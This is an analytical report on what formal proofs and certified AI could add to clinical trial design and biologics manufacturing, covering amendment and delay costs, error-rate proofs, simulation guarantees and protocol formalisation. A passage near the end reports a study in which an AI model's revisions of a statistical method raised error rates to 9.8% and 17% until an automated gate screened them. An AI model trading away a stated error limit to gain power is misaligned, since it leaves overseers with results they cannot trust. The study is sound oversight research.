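Getz, the director of the Tufts Center, estimates in *Doubling Down on Protocol Amendments and Deviations* that the industry spends $7–8 billion a year on amendments to Phase 2 and 3 trials in the United States, but his article does not explain how the centre calculated the total. The best-known figures for individual amendments come from the 2015 study, which found a median direct cost of $141,000 in Phase 2 and $535,000 in Phase 3 (Applied Clinical Trials, *Acknowledging Cycle Time Impact from Protocol Amendments*, 2016). Only seven companies supplied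 cost data, covering 52 protocols, and Medidata Solutions, which sells software for running trials, paid for part of the study. More recently, *Navigating Protocol Amendments* (Cole and Thurmond, 2026) puts the cost of a Phase 3 amendment at up to $1 million.

Only some of these costs were avoidable. Companies in the 2015 study judged 23% of their amendments completely avoidable and another 22% somewhat avoidable. The avoidable ones included fixes for contradictions in the protocol, design flaws, instructions that hospitals could not carry out, and entry criteria that too few patients met. Unavoidable ones followed from new safety data, changes in manufacturing or standard medical care, and requests from regulators. In the later study, companies called 77% of amendments unavoidable.

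Both studies may undercount avoidable amendments, because the companies judged their own work and a sponsor may prefer to blame a regulator or a change of strategy rather than its own drafting. But a formal proof would not necessarily have prevented the avoidable ones. About 35% of amendments in the 2015 study corrected typographical errors, often along with other changes, and a proofreader could catch many of those errors. Checking whether enough patients meet the entry criteria requires data about patients, and a proof would not correct errors in that data.

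An amendment can also be worth the money. In both studies, enrollment fell further below the original plan in amended trials than in unamended ones. Some sponsors may have recalculated how many patients they needed or dropped a burdensome requirement. If certified AI had gotten those protocols right at the start, it would have saved the sponsors only the cost of the amendment, because they already had the benefit of a smaller trial.

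Companies may also waste money on parts of a protocol that they never amend. In the slides *Clinical Trial Complexity*, Getz (2012) estimated that "non-core" procedures, roughly those that the main analysis does not need, made up 18% of the direct cost of a Phase 3 trial, or $1.7 million. Across the industry, that would come to more than the total cost of amendments. But researchers often collect extra data on purpose, to learn more about a disease or to plan the next trial. Whether the extra data is worth collecting is a matter of judgement, and companies can cut it without a formal proof.

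### What a day's delay costs

Delay could matter more than direct costs. In *Quantifying the Value of a Day of Delay in Drug Development*, Smith, DiMasi and Getz (2025) put the value of a day at about $800,000 in sales, after dividing the total sales of each of 645 drugs by the number of days since its launch. They rejected the figure of $4–5 million a day that people in the industry had repeated for decades, which they traced to the blockbuster drugs of the early 1990s. The same team's journal article, *New Estimates on the Cost of a Delay Day in Drug Development* (2024), gives about $500,000, as quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist (2024). Keeping the trial going adds an average of about $56,000 a day in Phase 3 and $24,000 in Phase 2.

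A 90-day delay in Phase 3 would therefore mean about $5 million in running costs, plus $45–72 million in lost sales if the drug is approved. With a 58% chance of approval, the expected loss of sales is $26–42 million, still far more than the direct cost of an amendment.

It is much less clear that amendments cause delays of this length. In the 2015 study, amended trials took about 90 days longer than unamended ones. Getz later wrote that a single Phase 3 amendment adds three months, and Cole and Thurmond give nearly the same figure. If every amendment added that much, a Phase 3 trial with the average number of amendments would lose more than ten months. Applied Clinical Trials' *Shining a Light on the Inefficiencies in Amendment Implementation* (2023) reports an even larger gap, with amended trials taking nearly three times as long from the first patient's first visit to the last patient's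 last visit. But amended trials tend to be larger and more complex and to run in more countries, so they would probably have taken longer even without the amendments.

Companies now need an average of 260 days to get a protocol amendment through its last ethics approval. Most trials continue during that time, since fewer than 2% of amendments paused recruitment or halted the trial. Confusion is a bigger problem than delay, because for an average of 215 days some hospitals follow the old protocol and others follow the new one.

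Lost sales are also not a reliable measure of the loss to society. Much of the money a company fails to earn stays with patients, insurers and health services. Society loses the benefit of having the drug earlier, which could be worth more or less than the sales. This matters because ARIA's criterion is value to everyone, not just to drug companies.

### An estimate for trials

These figures allow a rough estimate of what proofs could be worth in trial design. The estimate is the product of four factors: industry spending on trials, the share of that spending lost to avoidable faults, the share of that loss certified AI could prevent, and the share of those savings that ordinary tools would not have achieved.

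R&D World puts global spending on drug research and development at $276 billion in 2021. If trials account for 60% of this, they cost about $165 billion. Avoidable amendments cost between $1.6 billion (23% of $7 billion) and $3.6 billion (45% of $8 billion), or about 1–2% of trial spending. No one has measured the other two factors, so the values below are guesses.

| Factor | Low case | High case | Basis |
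|---|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on trials | $165 billion | $165 billion | Estimate |
| Share lost to avoidable amendments | 1.0% | 2.2% | Tufts Center figures |
| Share of the loss that certified AI could prevent | 10% | 50% | Guess |
| Share that ordinary tools would not have prevented | 10% | 50% | Guess |
| **Annual value of the proofs** | **About $16 million** | **About $900 million** | |

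The high case would meet Dalrymple's target of hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the low case would fall far short. An error in total spending would not change this result, because the loss share is calculated from a dollar amount. Better data on amendments would narrow the range only a little, since those figures differ between the cases by a factor of about two, while the two guesses together account for a factor of 25.

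Two adjustments would raise the result. Clarivate reports that the Tufts researchers put the cost of a Phase 3 amendment at three to four times the direct cost once indirect costs such as delay are included. If this held for all amendments, the high case would rise to about $3 billion. Applying the same two guesses to what companies could save by stopping failing trials halfway would add $12 million to $900 million.

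The fourth factor depends on how well the alternatives work. Drug companies were trying to prevent amendments long before anyone proposed certified AI. By 2016 Pfizer had a senior committee that reviewed every protocol before use, and Eli Lilly had patients and hospital staff act out a trial while its designers watched for problems. The number of amendments has risen since then. Either these methods do not work very well, which would leave more for certified AI to do, or most amendments have causes that no one can fix at the design stage. General-purpose AI models are another alternative, since they can already point out contradictions in a protocol, and a company can check each one by reading the passage, without a certificate.

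### What a lost batch costs

Much less public data exists on the production of biologics (drugs made by living cells). Manufacturers rarely publish what a batch costs or how many they throw away. HASH cites a 30% cut in rejected batches, but nobody can work out how much money that would save without knowing how many batches companies reject now.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a batch costs $2 million to make and yields 10 kilograms of an antibody, or $200 a gram. Staff, equipment and testing cost roughly the same however much the cells produce, so a higher yield makes each gram cheaper. A 35% increase in yield, the largest in Banner and colleagues' experiment, would cut the cost to about $148 a gram. The real saving would be smaller, because purifying more product costs more.

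If the batch fails, the manufacturer loses only the $2 million if it has enough stock to keep supplying its customers. Otherwise, it also loses sales. A drug that sells for $800,000 a day and takes 20 batches a year to supply brings in nearly $15 million per batch. Patients may also go without treatment, a harm that does not appear in the company's accounts. Valuing that harm would require knowing how many shortages begin with a bioreactor drifting out of its limits, and how many begin with contamination, faulty vial filling or a lack of raw materials.

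A certified controller that keeps sugar and oxygen within limits doesn't prevent a virus from contaminating the culture or a valve from leaking. The relevant loss is therefore smaller than the total value of rejected batches, just as the relevant loss in trials is smaller than the total cost of failed drugs. Every factor in the estimate below is a guess, including annual spending.

| Factor | Low case | High case |
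|---|---|---|
| Annual spending on making biologics | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Share lost to faults in bioreactor control | 0.5% | 5% |
| Share of the loss that certified AI could prevent | 10% | 50% |
| Share that ordinary tools would not have prevented | 10% | 50% |
| **Annual value of the proofs** | **About $1 million** | **About $750 million** |

The estimate's range is too wide to show whether production would meet ARIA's criterion. The loss to control faults affects the estimate most because it varies tenfold between the cases.

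Higher yields could be worth more than rescued batches. If all manufacturers got 10% more product from the same spending, they could make today's quantity for about 9% less, saving $1.8–5.5 billion a year on the spending assumed above. But HASH cites the 10% figure for golden-batch methods, which do not need proofs. A certificate would add to this only if it let manufacturers do something they would otherwise consider too risky, such as allowing an AI to change the feed without human approval.

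Manufacturers are at least well placed to replace these guesses with measurements. A company that makes dozens of batches of the same antibody each year has a record of every rejected batch and the reason for it, and can compare batches made with and without a new controller. A sponsor usually runs a Phase 3 trial only once, so it can't see how the same trial would have gone under a different protocol.

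## What can be proved about a trial's error rates

Before a trial starts, statisticians can calculate how often its rules would lead to a wrong conclusion. They need only the rules and some assumptions about how patients' results vary, so error rates are the part of a trial best suited to mathematical proof. Statisticians have made these calculations for decades without certified AI, so the value of a machine-checked proof depends on what it adds to them.

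### Type I error and power

Write θ for the facts that the researchers don't know, such as the share of patients who would respond to the drug. The null hypothesis is the set *H* of all values of θ for which the drug does not work, and *R* is the event that the trial declares success. A design controls Type I error at level α if

$$P_\theta(R) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ in } H$$

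This has the same form as the guarantee in a guaranteed-safe system. The set *H* replaces the behaviours that the world model allows, and a false success replaces the harm.

The proof is difficult mostly because the error limit must hold for every possibility in *H*. In the painkiller example, *H* contained only one possibility, that patients were equally likely to prefer either drug. If every patient gets the new drug and researchers consider a response rate of 5% or less worthless, *H* contains all rates from 0 to 5%. If they compare two groups, *H* contains every pair of equal response rates, because nobody knows how many patients would have recovered anyway. A design's error rate might be below α when 30% of both groups recover but above α when 60% do.

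Power is the same probability, $P_{\theta_1}(R)$, at one value θ₁ outside *H* that the researchers choose. A proof that a trial has 90% power is therefore much narrower than a proof about Type I error. It covers only the effect that the researchers assumed, and doesn't establish the trial's power if the drug's true effect is half as large.

### Several questions and several looks

Most large trials ask more than one question. If researchers test a useless drug on five unrelated outcomes, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false success is about 23%. Statisticians call this probability the familywise error rate. The simplest way to limit it is to divide the allowance. For *m* tests at levels α₁ to α_m,

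$$P(\text{at least one false success}) \le \alpha_1 + \alpha_2 + \dots + \alpha_m$$

Five tests at 1% each keep the chance of any false claim at or below 5%, whether or not the outcomes are related. Researchers can also put the outcomes in a fixed order, test each at the full 5%, and stop at the first one that fails. The trial can then make a false claim only if it passes the test for the first outcome in the order that the drug doesn't affect, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

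Looking at the data repeatedly causes a similar problem. Early results are unstable, and a trial that stops at the first significant result has several chances of a false positive. With five evenly spaced looks at the usual 5% level, the overall false positive rate is about 14%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a simulated trial of a treatment with no effect. When 143 patients had joined each group, 45 had done well in one group and 29 in the other, a significant difference at the 5% level. By the end the gap was still 16 patients, but the groups had grown so much that it was no longer significant.

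The remedy, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets it out, is to choose a threshold *u_k* for each look *k* so that

$$P(Z_k \ge u_k \text{ for some } k \le K) = \alpha$$

when the drug has no effect. Here *Z_k* is the difference between the groups at look *k*, measured in standard errors, and *K* is the number of looks. Many sets of thresholds satisfy this equation, so statisticians have proposed several rules. The table gives three common ones for five looks. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the drug had no effect.

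| Rule | p-value needed at the first four looks | p-value needed at the last look |
|---|---|---|
| Pocock | Below 0.016 | Below 0.016 |
| Peto | Below 0.001 | Below 0.05 |
| O'Brien–Fleming | Very low at first, then rising | Below about 0.04 |

A newer method, alpha spending, lets researchers use up the error allowance according to how much data they have, so they don't need to fix the dates of their looks at the data in advance. A Brazilian trial of clot removal after a stroke used it and stopped for success after following 174 of a planned 690 patients. Trials can also stop because success has become unlikely, as an American trial of intensive glucose control after a stroke did with 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients enrolled. Companies can therefore already get some of the savings from ending failing trials early, using rules that involve no AI or formal proof.

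### A correct proof with a false premise

Cancer researchers often use a two-stage design to screen new drugs in Phase 2. All patients receive the drug, and the trial ends early if too few respond. In *StatClaim*, Manathunga (2026) verified one such design with Lean, a programming language whose small core program checks mathematical proofs. In this design, researchers treat nine patients and stop if none responds. Otherwise they treat 15 more, and declare success if more than two of the 24 respond. They consider a response rate of 5% worthless, hope for 25%, and accept a 10% chance of error in either direction, which is common for an early screen.

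If each patient responds with probability *p*, the chance of success is

$$P_p(R) = P(\text{at least 3 of 24}) - (1-p)^9 \times P(\text{at least 3 of 15})$$

The subtracted term covers trials that would have reached three responses but stopped because none of the first nine patients responded. At *p* = 5% the formula gives 0.1159 − 0.6302 × 0.0362, or 0.0931. The chance of success rises with *p*, so checking 5% also covers every lower rate. At 25% the chance of success is 0.9028. The design therefore meets both targets. It also needs few patients, with an average of 14.5 when the drug's response rate is 5%.

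The guarantee depends on the researchers following the rule. If they ignored the instruction to stop and always treated 24 patients, the false-positive probability would be 11.6%, above the 10% limit. Trial monitoring committees often treat rules for stopping a failing trial as advice, so a design has to allow for that.

The 5% figure is a more serious weakness. The trial has no control group, so the researchers must rely on earlier studies for how many patients would respond without the new drug. The table shows how often a drug that adds nothing would pass the same rule at different true values of this background rate.

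| True background response rate | Chance of declaring a useless drug a success |
|---|---|
| 3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 9.3% |
| 7% | 19% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 15% | 63% |

At a background rate of 10%, the trial is wrong more than a third of the time. Manathunga's proof is still correct, because it covers only rates up to 5%. The same failure occurred in the tank whose cells ate more sugar than the model allowed.

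Researchers can easily make an error this large. *Prophylactic pirfenidone to prevent radiation-induced lung injury in ICI-pretreated lung cancer patients* describes a two-stage trial of a drug meant to reduce lung damage from radiotherapy. Two earlier studies had found such damage in 45% and 31% of patients, so the researchers assumed a rate of 40% and hoped the drug would lower it to 22%. They called 40% conservative, but when a drug is meant to lower a rate, the cautious assumption is the lower figure. If the true rate without the drug was 31%, half of the hoped-for reduction would be there even if the drug did nothing.

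*A Review of Perspectives on the Use of Randomization* (Grayling, Dimairo and colleagues, 2019) reports that 72.7% of single-arm Phase 2 cancer trials reached a positive conclusion, compared with 28.2% of those that randomised patients between treatments. Some of this gap may exist because the two kinds of trial test different drugs in different diseases. But the review also describes a simulation, based on data from a colorectal cancer study, that isolates the effect of the patient mix. When that mix differed modestly from the mix in earlier studies, single-arm trials produced two to four times as many false positives. In another survey in the review, 46% of the Phase 2 studies that needed historical data did not cite a source for it.

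The researchers could protect themselves by making a weaker assumption, such as that the background response rate is at most 10%. A one-stage trial of 40 patients that requires at least seven responses would then keep the false-positive probability just under 10%, and would still have 90% power if the drug achieves a 25% response rate. As with widening a world model, the guarantee covers more possibilities, but the trial needs more patients. The guarantee also still fails if the true rate is outside the assumed range. At a background rate of 15%, the larger trial would pass a useless drug 39% of the time.

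Adding a control group removes the need to assume a background rate. Manathunga's proof for Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two response rates, holds for every background rate from 0 to 100%. It still assumes that patients' results are independent and that the size of each group was fixed in advance, but researchers can largely ensure both. This too requires more patients. In one of Manathunga's examples, distinguishing a 40% response rate from a 10% one with 80% power and a 5% error limit takes 36 patients in each group. In the colorectal cancer simulation, randomised trials needed two to four times as many patients as single-arm ones.

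### StatClaim and its four grades of evidence

Manathunga's StatClaim is a small programming language for the statistical part of a protocol. The user declares the kind of data, the number of patients, the rule for stopping the trial, the null hypothesis and the test. A compiler, the program that reads these declarations, checks that they fit together. For example, it rejects a test for yes-or-no outcomes if the trial measures blood pressure. If the user replaces a fixed sample size with stopping whenever the data suggest it, the compiler withdraws the Type I error guarantee and prompts for a justification. It also reports that a missing justification is not evidence of a higher error rate.

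If the user requests a proof, the software builds one and Lean checks it, producing a certificate that other people can recheck. Many common methods have no formal proof yet, so StatClaim labels each claim with one of four grades.

| Grade | What supports the claim |
|---|---|
| Proved | A proof that Lean has checked |
| Conditional | A Lean-checked argument that combines several guarantees, which are themselves assumed |
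| Cited | A published result whose conditions match the declared design |
| Declared | The word of the person who wrote the file |

Manathunga tested the software on all 102 two-stage designs in the tables that the statistician Richard Simon published in 1989. Lean confirmed the error and power limits of every one. The tables also identify the designs that need the fewest patients, but Manathunga checked this only by numerical search. The recalculated values differed from four of the early-stopping probabilities printed in 1989. An existing statistics package, which uses no formal proof, matched Manathunga's figures in all four cases.

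A real Phase 3 plan was much harder to cover. Manathunga encoded the main tests from AstraZeneca's plan for AERISTO, a trial of inhaled drugs for the lung disease COPD, with 500 patients in each group. The plan tests three primary hypotheses under a shared error allowance of 2.5%, which passes between them as each succeeds. If all three succeed, the plan tests four secondary outcomes in a fixed order.

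None of the individual tests received the top grade. They rely on statistical models that are accurate for large samples, and StatClaim can only cite the literature on these. It also only cites the scheme for sharing the allowance among the primary hypotheses. Lean checked the argument for testing the outcomes in order, but that result holds only if all the others do. The weakest grade in the file is therefore "cited", which is roughly the support the plan had before anyone encoded it. The plan's four statements about power matched Manathunga's calculations, which were ordinary approximations rather than proofs.

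The encoding omits much of the plan, including the rules for deciding which patients to include in each analysis and what to do if the main model fails to fit. One detail that Manathunga did encode shows how a proof could be about the wrong hypothesis. For a score of early-morning symptoms, the plan specifies how much worse the new drug may be than the older one, but neither the plan nor the protocol specifies whether a high score means better or worse health. Manathunga followed the plan's minus sign, which implies that high is better, and listed this as an assumption. If it is wrong, the encoded hypothesis points in the wrong direction, and Lean would not detect the error.

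Manathunga acknowledges that StatClaim cannot establish that the statistical model describes the patients a hospital recruits, or that researchers chose their main outcome before they saw the results. Users must also trust the software that translates their declarations into statements for Lean. Some proofs work by listing every possible result, which becomes too slow for large trials. StatClaim also has no formal proofs yet for many adaptive designs, whose error rates are the hardest to check by other means.

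### Continuous Simulation Extension

When a design is too complicated for a formula, statisticians simulate it. They assume values for the unknown response rates, have a computer run thousands of imaginary trials, count the false successes, and repeat this for other values. *Rapid evaluation and calibration of Bayesian group sequential designs via conjugate-mixture semi-simulation* (2026), for example, checks designs at nine assumed rates for the control group, from 15% to 50%. Strictly speaking, these simulations do not establish the error at untested rates, such as 22% or 47%.

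A hidden peak between two nearby points may be unlikely in a design that a person drew up, but it is more of a worry when a computer has searched thousands of designs for the one with the most power. Sklar points out in *rigorous validation with proof by simulation* that such a search tends to favour designs whose false positives occur where nobody checks.

In *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods* (2024), Yang, Thompson and Sklar close the gaps with a method they call Continuous Simulation Extension.

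1. The user chooses a limited region of possible response rates, such as 27% to 73% for each treatment.
2. The software divides the region into small tiles and runs many simulated trials at one point in each tile.
3. It replaces the observed share of false successes with a slightly higher figure, to allow for luck in the simulations.
4. A mathematical inequality limits how much higher the error could be anywhere else in the tile.
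5. The highest limit across all the tiles is the guarantee for the whole region.

The fourth step works because two similar response rates produce similar data. A trial's decision depends only on its data, so its chance of declaring success can't change much between the two rates, however complicated the rules are. Yang and colleagues' inequality puts a number on this. For a measurement that follows a bell curve, if the error is *a* at the simulated point, then at a distance of *v* standard errors it is at most

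$$a^{\,1-1/q}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{(q-1)\,v^2}{2}\right)$$

for any *q* of 1 or more, and the software picks the *q* that gives the lowest limit. Take a simple test whose error is 1.36% at one point and 2.5% a quarter of a standard error away. Knowing only the 1.36%, the inequality gives a limit of 2.73% at the other point. An older and better-known result, Pinsker's inequality, gives almost 14%, which would be useless here.

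Users can apply the method to a finished design to get an upper limit on its error rate at a confidence level such as 95%. They can also let the software set the threshold for success so that the error rate stays below the target. In that case, the guarantee holds on average over the random simulations. Running too few simulations reduces the trial's power without weakening this guarantee, so sponsors have a reason to run more.

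The main example is a combined Phase 2 and 3 trial suggested by an FDA official. It starts with three treatment groups and a control group, and enrols at most 800 patients. At each of three interim analyses, treatments can be dropped, the trial stopped, or one treatment promoted to a second stage, based on a statistical model that pools evidence across the groups. The second stage has one more interim analysis and a final analysis. Each of the four groups has an unknown response rate.

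Covering the region with the smallest tiles would have taken 281 trillion tiles. Yang and colleagues used small tiles only where the error was high, which reduced the number to 38.6 million. They still needed 960 billion simulated trials, which took five days on a single graphics processor. At $3 an hour, renting the processor would cost about $360. The resulting design keeps its error at or below 2.5% throughout the region. The true maximum is probably about 2.3%, so the design gives up little power to guarantee that limit.

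They also found that the error rate was highest when two treatments matched the control, at a response rate of about 62%, and the third did much worse, at 27%. A statistician might not have checked this case, because the natural one to check is where all three treatments are exactly as good as the control. The third treatment's poor result made the groups look dissimilar, so the model pooled less evidence across them, and chance was more likely to produce a false positive.

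The other example shows how large such an oversight can be. In a trial of one drug in four groups of patients, the error rate was low when the drug worked in none of the groups, the case for which the original designers had tuned the trial. In some cases where the drug worked in only some of the groups, the upper limit on the error rate was as high as 60%.

The guarantee holds only within the region. If the worst treatment in the Phase 2 and 3 example has a response rate below 27%, the error can rise to about 3.1%. A wider region would cover this but would take more computing. The computing needed also grows quickly with the number of unknowns, and Yang and colleagues have shown the method to be practical only for up to four. The guarantee also assumes that patients' results follow one of a family of standard statistical distributions, and no simulation can test whether they do.

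No published trial appears to have used the method since 2024. Yang and colleagues released their software as open source but said it needed much more work before general use. Their examples cover only yes-or-no outcomes and normally distributed data. Many cancer trials measure survival time, which the theory covers but the examples do not.

### What proofs add to existing methods

For simple designs, a formal proof adds little to an exact calculation, in which a computer adds up the probabilities of all results that would count as a success. Ordinary calculation also showed that all 102 of Simon's designs met their targets. Lean ruled out a mistake in the software that did the arithmetic, which is useful, although such mistakes are rarely the main risk.

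Type I error rates can now be calculated exactly for some complicated designs too. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (Baas, Pin and colleagues, 2025) covers trials that change the odds of receiving each treatment after every patient. Changing the odds can increase power, but one such design with a standard test had a Type I error of up to 82.2% in a trial of 50 people. Baas and colleagues replace the standard test with an exact one that keeps the error within its limit for every background response rate. They separate the part of each result's probability that depends on the trial's rules from the part that depends on the unknown response rates, so the long calculation is needed only once. The method works for trials of up to 1,000 participants, compared with an earlier limit of about 100.

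Statisticians have a more efficient rule for repeated looks at a trial's data than the one used in the formal proofs. StatClaim handles five looks by dividing the error allowance between them, which gives each look 1% if the shares are equal. Pocock's rule allows about 1.6% at each look for the same overall error, because it accounts for the close correlation between results at successive looks. A sponsor who insisted on the machine-checked version would therefore lose some power or need more patients, at least until someone formalises Pocock's rule.

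A proof adds most to simulation, because simulating every combination of unknowns soon becomes impossible. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) give an example with four treatments, 100 possible values for each unknown average and 1,000 simulations per combination, where testing a single hypothesis takes a billion simulated experiments. They show that a common shortcut, simulating only at the averages estimated from the data, can push the error rate well above its target. They instead assume slightly better results for the other treatments than the data suggest, which needs only the original 1,000 simulations. However, their proof that this controls the error rate holds only as the experiment becomes very large, not for any particular number of patients. Continuous Simulation Extension gives a guarantee for the actual number of patients but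 needs far more computing.

The case for strict checks is stronger when an AI proposes the statistical method. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) had the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly revise a system for analysing bioequivalence studies, which test whether a product delivers the same amount of drug to the body as an existing one. It was asked to increase the system's statistical power without exceeding a 5% error rate. When the researchers accepted every revision, the error rate reached 9.8%.

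The researchers then added a separate program that tested each revision on newly simulated studies in which the products were not equivalent. The program accepted a revision only if an upper limit on the revision's error rate was below 4.52% in every scenario. The chance of ever accepting a faulty revision is at most 0.5%, however many the AI proposes, because each successive revision receives a smaller share of a fixed risk allowance, much as alpha spending divides an allowance between interim looks at the data. No accepted version had an error rate above 4.5%, and the system ended with 82% of the power it would have had if the researchers had known every revision's true error rate.

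In a second experiment, on tests of new features for a shopping app, the AI proposed checking the results every day, which raised the error rate to 17%. After the gate rejected this, the AI devised a rule that allowed early decisions only on very strong evidence, with an adjusted threshold on the last day. This rule is close to one O'Brien and Fleming proposed in the 1970s.

This arrangement is very similar to guaranteed-safe AI, except that the gate relies on statistical tests where Dalrymple would prefer a formal proof. Here the weaker evidence seems to have been enough. The remaining weakness was again in the model. The error was above 5% in at most 24 of 690 scenarios that the gate had not simulated. It reached 5.8% when people's chance of dropping out depended on their results, as it often does in real trials. A formal proof that assumed dropout was unrelated to results would have missed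 this problem too.

Proofs are also getting easier to produce. AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, and most of the theorems behind trial statistics are much easier than that. The gaps in StatClaim, such as the large-sample methods in the COPD plan and the better rules for repeated looks at the data, are mostly known mathematics that nobody has yet formalized in Lean. AI could fill many of them soon. But it could not find the true background response rate by proving theorems, or learn whether a higher symptom score means better or worse symptoms.

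Making error control easier to prove would still prevent few of the losses estimated earlier, since protocols are not usually amended because of a miscalculated Type I error rate. The larger opportunity is in adaptive designs, which could need fewer patients or less time but can have error rates that are hard to establish. In an FDA pilot programme that Yang and colleagues cite, regulators asked for extra simulations in three of five case studies. A guarantee over a whole region might have made some of those requests unnecessary, but nobody has measured how much time that would save, or how many sponsors avoid such designs because of the extra work.

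## Turning a trial protocol into a formal specification

A computer can check a proof about a trial only after someone has translated the relevant parts of the protocol from English into logic or code. The economic case for certified AI depends on this translation, but a precise translation can still miss what the experts care about. For example, an encoded rule might exclude patients whom the researchers meant to include.

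### An eligibility criterion

Suppose a trial is open to people with "type 2 diabetes within the past five years, a current HbA1c below 7.0 and adequate social support for follow-up". HbA1c is a blood test that reflects a person's average sugar level over the previous two or three months. The wording combines examples from *SatIR*, in which Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe software that helps patients find trials they could join. A first translation might be

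$$\text{eligible} = D \land (H < 7.0) \land S$$

where *D* is true if the patient has had diabetes within the past five years, *H* is the test result, and *S* is true if the patient has adequate support. Before a computer can evaluate this, the programmer has to settle several questions that the English leaves open.

| Wording | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| "Within the past five years" | Must the diagnosis fall in that period, or is it enough to have had diabetes during it? | Someone diagnosed eight years ago qualifies only under the second reading |
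| "Below 7.0" | In which units? | Some laboratories report 7.0% as 53 mmol/mol, so a program that ignored units would reject their patients |
| "Current" | How old can the test result be? | A patient's result may have changed since a test six months ago |
| No test result on record | Should the program reject the patient, admit them or ask for a test? | Many records are incomplete |
| "Adequate social support" | Who decides, and on what grounds? | Two doctors may disagree about the same patient |

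Zhou and colleagues use language models to translate such text into code, about 360 lines for a typical trial. They match medical terms to a standard vocabulary of more than 350,000 concepts. When a fact is missing from a patient's record, a language model judges whether a doctor would have written it down if it were true. A patient whose record mentions only appendicitis can therefore match a trial for acute appendicitis, since a doctor might leave out "acute", but not one for a ruptured appendix, which a doctor would probably record. Social support remains a yes-or-no variable described in plain English. Zhou and colleagues accept that no formal language can express every clinical nuance.

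Lenient defaults suit a trial search tool, because doctors check the matches later and hiding a suitable trial is worse than showing an unsuitable one. Software that decided who could take an experimental drug would need stricter defaults, so the same English sentence can need different formal translations for different uses.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that their search finds every trial whose formula fits the patient's. But on a standard test set, it found only 92–94% of the suitable trials. If the proof and the software are correct, either the formulas for the missed trials wrongly excluded the patient or the test set wrongly listed those trials as suitable.

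### A safety-stopping rule

In many Phase 1 cancer trials, researchers give small groups of patients increasing doses and stop when too many have serious side effects. Suppose the rule is to stop raising the dose if at least two of six patients have a "dose-limiting toxicity". In symbols, the trial stops if

$$X_1 + X_2 + \dots + X_6 \ge 2$$

where *X_i* is 1 if patient *i* has a qualifying side effect within *W* days of the first dose, and 0 otherwise. The counting is trivial. Most of the work is in deciding what to count and for how long.

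In *TrialDesignBench*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had to extract these details from hundreds of protocols: the definition of a dose-limiting toxicity, the version of the grading scale for side effects, the length of the observation window, and the conditions for starting the next dose. They warn that a phrase such as "every 3 weeks for 9 weeks" means a 63-day window, because the three weeks are only the interval between check-ups.

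A programmer who entered 21 days instead of 63 would make the stopping rule much weaker. Suppose 30% of patients at some dose would have a qualifying side effect within 63 days, and the risk is constant over that period. The chance that at least two of six patients have one, which would stop the trial, is 58%. If the program counts only the first 21 days, the chance of stopping falls to 14%. A verifier could prove that the trial follows either version of the rule.

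The rule also has to cover patients whose observation is incomplete. If someone leaves the trial after ten days without a side effect, the researchers could count that person as safe, replace them or leave them out. If the next group can start before the current one has finished its 63 days, the rule needs a way to count patients who are still under observation. People with advanced cancer often become ill for reasons unrelated to the drug, so a doctor usually has to judge whether the drug caused the problem, and a program can record that judgement but can't check it.

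### What can be formalised

Doses, numeric limits and schedules are the easiest parts of a protocol to translate. In *Temporal Ensemble Logic for Integrative Representation of the Entirety of Clinical Trials*, Li, Huang and colleagues write the timetable of an Alzheimer's trial as a formula. It allows four weeks for a baseline visit, then 24 weeks of treatment and ten weeks of follow-up, with the final assessment at week 38. The formula counts from the first cognitive tests, so the assessment comes 34 weeks after treatment starts. Writing the formula forces the designers to choose a starting point, which matters because a hospital that counted from the first dose would assess its patients four weeks late.

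Some older logics can express the order of events but not the time between them. Others can set time limits but cannot directly require, for example, a second dose exactly 14 days after the first and a visit seven days after that. Li and colleagues' logic can express such requirements. No program can settle every question written in the full logic, but they found it practical to check patients' records against the simpler formulas that trials need.

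Formal rules also make it possible to check one part of a trial against another. In pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element*, Ece Kalvaci, a software engineer at Lindus Health, gives the example of a protocol that requires patients to report symptoms daily while the trial's software reminds them weekly. A language model might notice this conflict but could not guarantee that there are no others, whereas a logic solver often can, for the rules that someone has encoded. Such contradictions are among the avoidable causes of protocol amendments, so formalisation is most likely to save money by catching them.

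Regulators have made protocols somewhat easier to process by adopting the international M11 template, which gives every protocol the same sections. It took effect in the EU in June 2026, according to EMA's *M11 Template* (2025). But the template standardises where information goes more than what it means. HL7's *Evidence Based Medicine on FHIR Implementation Guide* includes a machine-readable protocol template, but still calls for a summary of the trial's objectives in nontechnical language.

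Other aims never appear in a protocol as rules. A researcher can easily encode "the main outcome is tumour size at 12 weeks", but a solver cannot determine whether patients care more about living longer or having fewer side effects. A formula can also specify the dose of the older drug in the control group, but it takes medical judgment to decide whether that dose is high enough for a fair comparison. A company that wants its new drug to look good has a reason to set the dose too low.

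Even an aim that experts once agreed on can change. Researchers running early cancer trials traditionally looked for the highest dose that patients could tolerate. Through Project Optimus, FDA now wants them to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm, which may be lower. A certificate that an older design reliably finds the highest tolerable dose would still be correct, but it would not show that the design finds the dose FDA now wants.

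### The Lindus Health and Oxford pilot

In April 2025, Lindus Health announced "Transforming clinical trial design using safe and reliable AI", its ARIA pilot with Nobuko Yoshida's computer science group at Oxford (Lindus Health, 2025). The partners planned a system that would recommend good practice to trial designers and give mathematical guarantees for its advice. The company promised much shorter set-up times, lower costs and greater accuracy.

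The announcement contains almost nothing about methods. The University of Oxford gives more detail about an ARIA project that Yoshida leads with Dave Parker, but doesn't name Lindus Health. The project uses models of business processes in which each step has a probability, and it uses a program called PRISM to calculate how likely a process is to reach a given state.

If the pilot used the same tools, it may have dealt more with how a trial runs than with its statistics. In a simple model, each patient might have a 90% chance of attending each of six visits. If absences are independent, about 53% of patients would attend all six. PRISM can do this kind of calculation for processes with many branches and loops. But the 90% would have to come from data on earlier trials, and someone would have to decide how many missed visits are too many.

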